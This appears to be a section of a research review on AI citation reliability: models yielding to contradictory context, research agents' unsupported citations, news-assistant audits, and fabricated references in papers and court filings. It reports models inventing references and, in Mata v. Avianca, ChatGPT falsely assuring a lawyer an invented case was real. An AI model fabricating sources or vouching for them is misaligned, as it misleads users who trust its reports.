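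Larger Qwen models relied on their weights more, with rates rising from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest when the year changed by 18–40 years. An 8-billion-weight Llama model reached 15.7%, almost twice the rate of a Qwen model of similar size, so size was not the only factor. Increasing the number of worked examples in the prompt from none to four raised the rate from 5.4% to 12.6%.

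The effect of adding more documents is less clear. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment with 50–100 passages in which models gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. Abbas and colleagues found no significant difference between one passage and ten.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least likely to change models' answers about facts that vary over time, even though training data contains several versions of such facts, which might be expected to make the answers easier to change. Whether a fact varies over time predicted this better than the popularity of its subject did. Documents may therefore often fail to correct models on the kind of fact for which people need an up-to-date source, such as who holds an office.

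Advanced models can also abandon correct answers when a text contradicts them. In another study cited by *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that tested its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. A user's question can mislead a model in the same way. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to questions about the news, chatbots that had scored 88–96% fell to 19–70%. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Spotting the false detail didn't guarantee a correct answer, since the chatbot that spotted it most often ranked second in accuracy.

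A better response is to report the conflict. The largest Qwen model did so in about a quarter of the year-swapping cases, with answers that gave both the year in the passage and the year from memory, and stated that the source looked wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. Researchers have also looked for parts of a network that make it rely on memory or on the document, hoping to adjust the balance between the two. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that these parts can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting one may not work reliably.

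### Agents that write long reports

Research agents search many times and combine what they find into a long report with citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. In each system, searcher models condense web pages, researcher models turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator model assembles the report. Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit.

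A low score can have different causes. Most of MS-Agent's errors were missing, incomplete or misdirected citations. Its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the web pages behind them, so a reader couldn't check even correct statements. The errors of TrajectoryKit, which used a small open model for every role, were more serious. About 95% were statements that its own material did not support, often precise statistics attached to sources that didn't contain them.

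Most mistakes arose when a model combined several documents. Of the extracts that AI-Q's searchers took from single pages, 3.8% were faulty, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in its researchers' notes. Even so, Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. That figure may overstate the orchestrator's role, because their method works backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. A mistake by the orchestrator can therefore hide an earlier one by a researcher.

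They then tried two simple fixes on 50 tasks. Giving the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling it not to use information without a citation raised the share to 69.6%. Each of these figures has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so chance could explain much of the improvement.

More searching can make citations worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each citation in reports by 14 models had a working link, led to a relevant page and supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who only checks that a link opens a page on the right subject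 would miss most of these failures.

When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links generally still worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models had trouble keeping facts from so many sources separate, which is consistent with the errors AI-Q made when combining documents. The scoring may also have contributed to the drop, because it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. This could lower the score of a report that puts a citation only at the end of a passage.

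Scores from separate tests are hard to compare because the tests use different methods. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search on the benchmark DeepResearch Bench. On DRACO, a benchmark that uses tasks from real users of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

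Most of these tests also count a citation as correct if the agent accurately repeats a false claim from the cited page. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim from its citation to the supporting passage and then checks whether the source is reliable.

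## Audits of assistants in use and of fabricated references in print

Some audits question commercial assistants, whose model, search engine and hidden instructions can change from day to day. Others search finished documents, such as journal articles and court filings, for fabricated references.

### Questions about the news

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could find the source of a passage. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They checked the answers to all 1,600 queries by hand.

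The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more answers right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, because they declined to answer less often.

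The researchers chose only excerpts whose source appeared in Google's first three results. The test therefore shows that the tools missed pages an ordinary search could find, but not how often Google would find the source of a random excerpt. Some publishers blocked some of the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In those cases a tool might have had no access to the article, and the best reply was to say that it couldn't find the source. The researchers tested each tool on each excerpt only once, so another run might have given different answers.

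A few months later, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 30 ordinary questions, such as "Who is the Pope?". For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the questions and rated 2,709 replies. According to DW (2025), the journalists didn't know which assistant had written each reply.

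They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies, but only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%. These replies cited a page that didn't support them, gave no source, or described a source nobody could check. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its replies, compared with 15–24% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure of 45% would have been about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, at 18–22%.

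Outdated answers were among the most common factual errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming Francis as pope, though he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot included the date of Francis's death in the same answer. It also gave the BBC an answer describing a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a 2006 BBC article. Search doesn't prevent such errors if it returns an old page and the model fails to account for the date.

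Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would do and which may have made sourcing worse. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the pope was, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle as evidence that Francis was the first pope from Latin America. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because they want AI companies to credit and link to their work. Hiding the assistants' names prevents raters from favouring one over another, but raters could still judge all of them harshly.

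The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among the replies from the BBC's own tests, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The BBC used paid or business versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison doesn't follow the same products over time. The EBU called for enforceable rules on AI companies in July 2026, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results. Those results are for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old.

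### The same questions every day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested newer assistants for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* by asking leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then scored the replies to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

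Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several models also gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout the country. Rules can differ between England and Scotland, so an answer may have a real source and still be wrong for the person asking. Some models attributed claims to sources more clearly than others.

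Daily repetition can reveal changes that the Tow Center's single run would have missed. Seventy days of replies provide a good deal of evidence about how stable a model's answers to these 22 questions are, but little about its answers to other questions.

In a separate trial that Full Fact reported in August 2026, reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims they were checking. They asked just before publishing each article and again after it appeared. Over five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several models sometimes made the same error, and Full Fact counted these together. It did not report how many questions were asked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

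About 27 of the 33 earlier errors concerned images or video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. These errors reflect how well models identify pictures more than whether they know facts.

The second round of questions is more informative about sources, because Full Fact had by then published its fact checks. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now answered correctly. Grok and one Gemini model used the charity's check on an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, to give the right answer, but two other Gemini models still called the image real. Grok also withdrew its false attribution of a remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor. Other news outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime,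 so Full Fact's articles may not have led to every correction.

Google objected that Full Fact had used old models through a channel for developers, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. These are fair criticisms of the test as a measure of what most users see. Google also said that its own website consistently debunked the same claims when it tried them again. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were available, so the results can't show what users would have read while the claims were new.

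### References requested from models

A checker can look up each academic reference in a database. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten models working without search. The models were small or mid-sized, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the topics came from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI.

A program compared each citation with three databases and scored it out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser classed any citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated. By this standard, the hallucination rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

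Many of these citations probably refer to real papers. A citation with the right authors and year but a title only half similar to the real one scores 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 and fails. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 of them as genuine. Lowering the pass mark to 65 cuts the range to 9.3–23.8% and the overall rate from about 42% to 17%. The lower figures better estimate how often these models cited works that don't exist, because the higher ones also include badly garbled references to real works.

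By the stricter count, the models failed on 74.1% of citations when Naser asked for advances from 2020 to 2025, and on 55.0% when he asked for the most influential papers. Both figures are well above the overall rate of 42%, apparently because that rate includes prompts that gave the models a list of papers to choose from. By subject, the rate ranged from 26.6% for AI to 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser thinks the training data covers AI research more thoroughly, which would fit the link other studies found between citation counts and accuracy.

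### Whether the request causes the fabrication

Naser also collected 3,030 replies to prompts that asked for an explanation of a topic but not for references, and none contained a formal citation. He concludes that the prompt induces fabrication, which is not an intrinsic tendency of the models.

The prompts can't support that conclusion, because the system prompt told the models "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the question repeated the instruction. The result shows that ten models followed this instruction 3,030 times. To learn whether models volunteer references, a researcher would have to ask for an explanation without mentioning citations.

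Asking for references creates an opportunity for error, since a reply without references can't contain a false one. Naser's main prompt also told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but to list at least eight. A model that can correctly cite only five suitable papers must either list fewer than eight or invent three. The two GPT-5 models produced about half as many citations as most of the others and had the lowest rates on the strict count, perhaps because they more often stopped when they ran out of papers they could cite correctly.

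But what the model has learned must matter too, because the same wording led to far more failures in structural engineering than in AI. Fabrication seems to require a demand for references, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a tendency to fill that gap rather than report it. Varying the request from "any you know" to eight papers would show how much the demand contributes.

### Agreement between models

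Invented references tend to differ from one model to the next. Among titles that only one model produced for a prompt, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of titles that two models produced and 95.6% of those that three or more produced. When a single model was given the same prompt three times, 88.9% of the citations that appeared in at least two runs were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared in only one.

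The rise from 16.5% to 95.6% overstates what a user would gain, because the 16.5% covers only titles that a single model gave. Across all citations, including repeats, about 58% passed the strict test. If Naser's calculation included the prompts that supplied a list of papers, some of the agreement would be artificial, because models choosing from the same list would agree on real titles without recalling any of them.

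Agreement between models is also least useful for rare subjects. The real papers that the models cited had a median of 359 to about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in these fields have 50 to 100. A reader who keeps only the titles that three models agree on will mostly keep famous papers and discard real but obscure ones along with the invented ones. Even when the models agree on a title, the paper may not support the claim.

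### Fabricated references in the published record

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fabricated references that authors had failed to catch. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

Their software first searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of the titles. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as web pages, and cleaned up titles that the software had read badly. This left 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a search of Google Scholar.

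Some references fail every search for ordinary reasons, such as a typing error or an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the total number of fabricated references rather than labeling individual ones. They measured the rate of unmatched references before chatbots came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and treated the later excess as fabricated. Suppose an archive receives a million references a month, and 1.0% were unmatched before 2023. If 1.4% are unmatched now, that is 14,000 a month instead of the expected 10,000, so an estimated 4,000 are fabricated.

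The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data.

| Archive | Main subjects | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |

SSRN had by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central had the most fabricated references because it is much larger. The researchers examined only a tenth of its recent papers, so they must have scaled up its monthly figure. They estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four archives in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued through December.

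Zhao and colleagues consider this a lower bound. A real title with the wrong authors counts as a match, and so does a real paper that doesn't support the claim. The Google Scholar step may also miss some fabrications, because it accepts a title that several papers have cited, even if they all copied the same invented reference. The researchers found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

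The estimate could be too high if something besides AI made references harder to match after 2022, such as a shift towards sources that the databases don't cover. This is less likely to be the main explanation because the rise appeared in all four archives, even though the researchers extracted references from them in different ways. Also, arXiv fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same pattern held for individual papers.

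Most affected papers contain only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with up to 10% unmatched rose by 3.6 points. This suggests that many authors accept a few suggestions from a model without checking them, and that wholly machine-written papers are not the main source. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers, so they may have been less able to recognise that a title didn't exist.

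### Who gets the credit and what gets through

Nobody knows which unmatched references are fabricated, so the researchers gave each one a probability of being fabricated. In the example above, this probability would be 4,000/14,000, or about 29%. They used these probabilities to estimate how fabricated references differ from real ones.

Fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than real ones to name an author with a publication record. When they did name a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. A model trained on many texts that pair a well-known name with a topic may attach that name to an invented title. Matching errors could also explain part of the difference, since an invented name that is common is more likely to match someone who has published a lot. To limit such errors, the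 researchers accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the person's work.

The real references in these papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. This could affect who gets credit more than the fabricated references do, because the real ones are far more numerous and no database search will flag them as errors.

Neither moderators nor journals removed most of the fabrications. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed its moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The second figure covers only papers that a journal accepted. It reflects corrections by editors, reviewers and authors before publication, but not rejections,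 and journals may have rejected preprints with worse reference lists.

The study can't identify the models responsible. A published reference list doesn't record which assistant the author used, what the prompt was or whether search was on. It also doesn't show whether the author copied a reference from a model or from another paper. The study's method also estimates an excess across thousands of references, so it can't pick out the fabricated ones to trace.

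The timing of the rise is only weak evidence of its cause. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants with search made it easier to generate citations. In controlled tests, however, search greatly reduced the number of references that didn't exist. More authors may have started asking assistants for references, which would raise the total even if each request had become less likely to produce a fabricated one.

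### Invented cases in court

Court cases can show where a fabricated citation came from, which a reference list does not, because a judge can order the lawyer to explain it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT.

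Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. It replied that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge, Kevin Castel, fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Schwartz's check failed because he asked the same system that had produced the citation. A search of one of those databases would have found no such case.

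Lawyers kept making such mistakes after the case became famous. Zhao and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from April 2026 in which the leading law firm Sullivan & Cromwell said AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing.

Legal research tools that search real case law reduce the risk of invented cases but have not always removed it. In 2024, researchers at Stanford tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with more than 200 questions. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the answers were wrong or cited a source that didn't support them. These figures are for early versions of the products and include errors about real cases, so they don't show how often the tools invented cases.

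### Which errors get counted

The choice of questions can change an audit's result as much as the choice of assistant. In the EBU test, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of replies about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The choice of questions may also help explain why two audits published in August 2026 reached different conclusions. Full Fact reported 39 errors, while *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had based those questions on known false narratives. Full Fact asked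 about claims before it had published its own checks, when a search was less likely to find a correction.

Audits also differ in how much human checking comes before the count. The EBU's journalists rated replies as the assistants gave them, including errors that a careful user would have caught. Few users may be that careful. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Zhao and colleagues counted references that authors had already had a chance to remove.

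This is why the 0.39% on arXiv can't be compared directly with the 9–24% in Naser's more lenient count. Suppose a fifth of the references that models suggest are invented. If models suggested 2% of all arXiv references and authors caught none of the invented ones, the published rate would be 0.4%. It would also be 0.4% if models suggested 20% of the references and authors caught nine in ten of the invented ones. The published rate alone therefore can't show whether authors rarely use models for references and never check them, or often use them and usually check.

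Court cases are the most exposed to reporting bias. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions that deal with material invented by AI, but a case can enter it only if someone notices the problem and a court mentions it. As opponents and judges learn to check citations, recorded cases could rise even while fabrications fall. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same search on old and new papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them.
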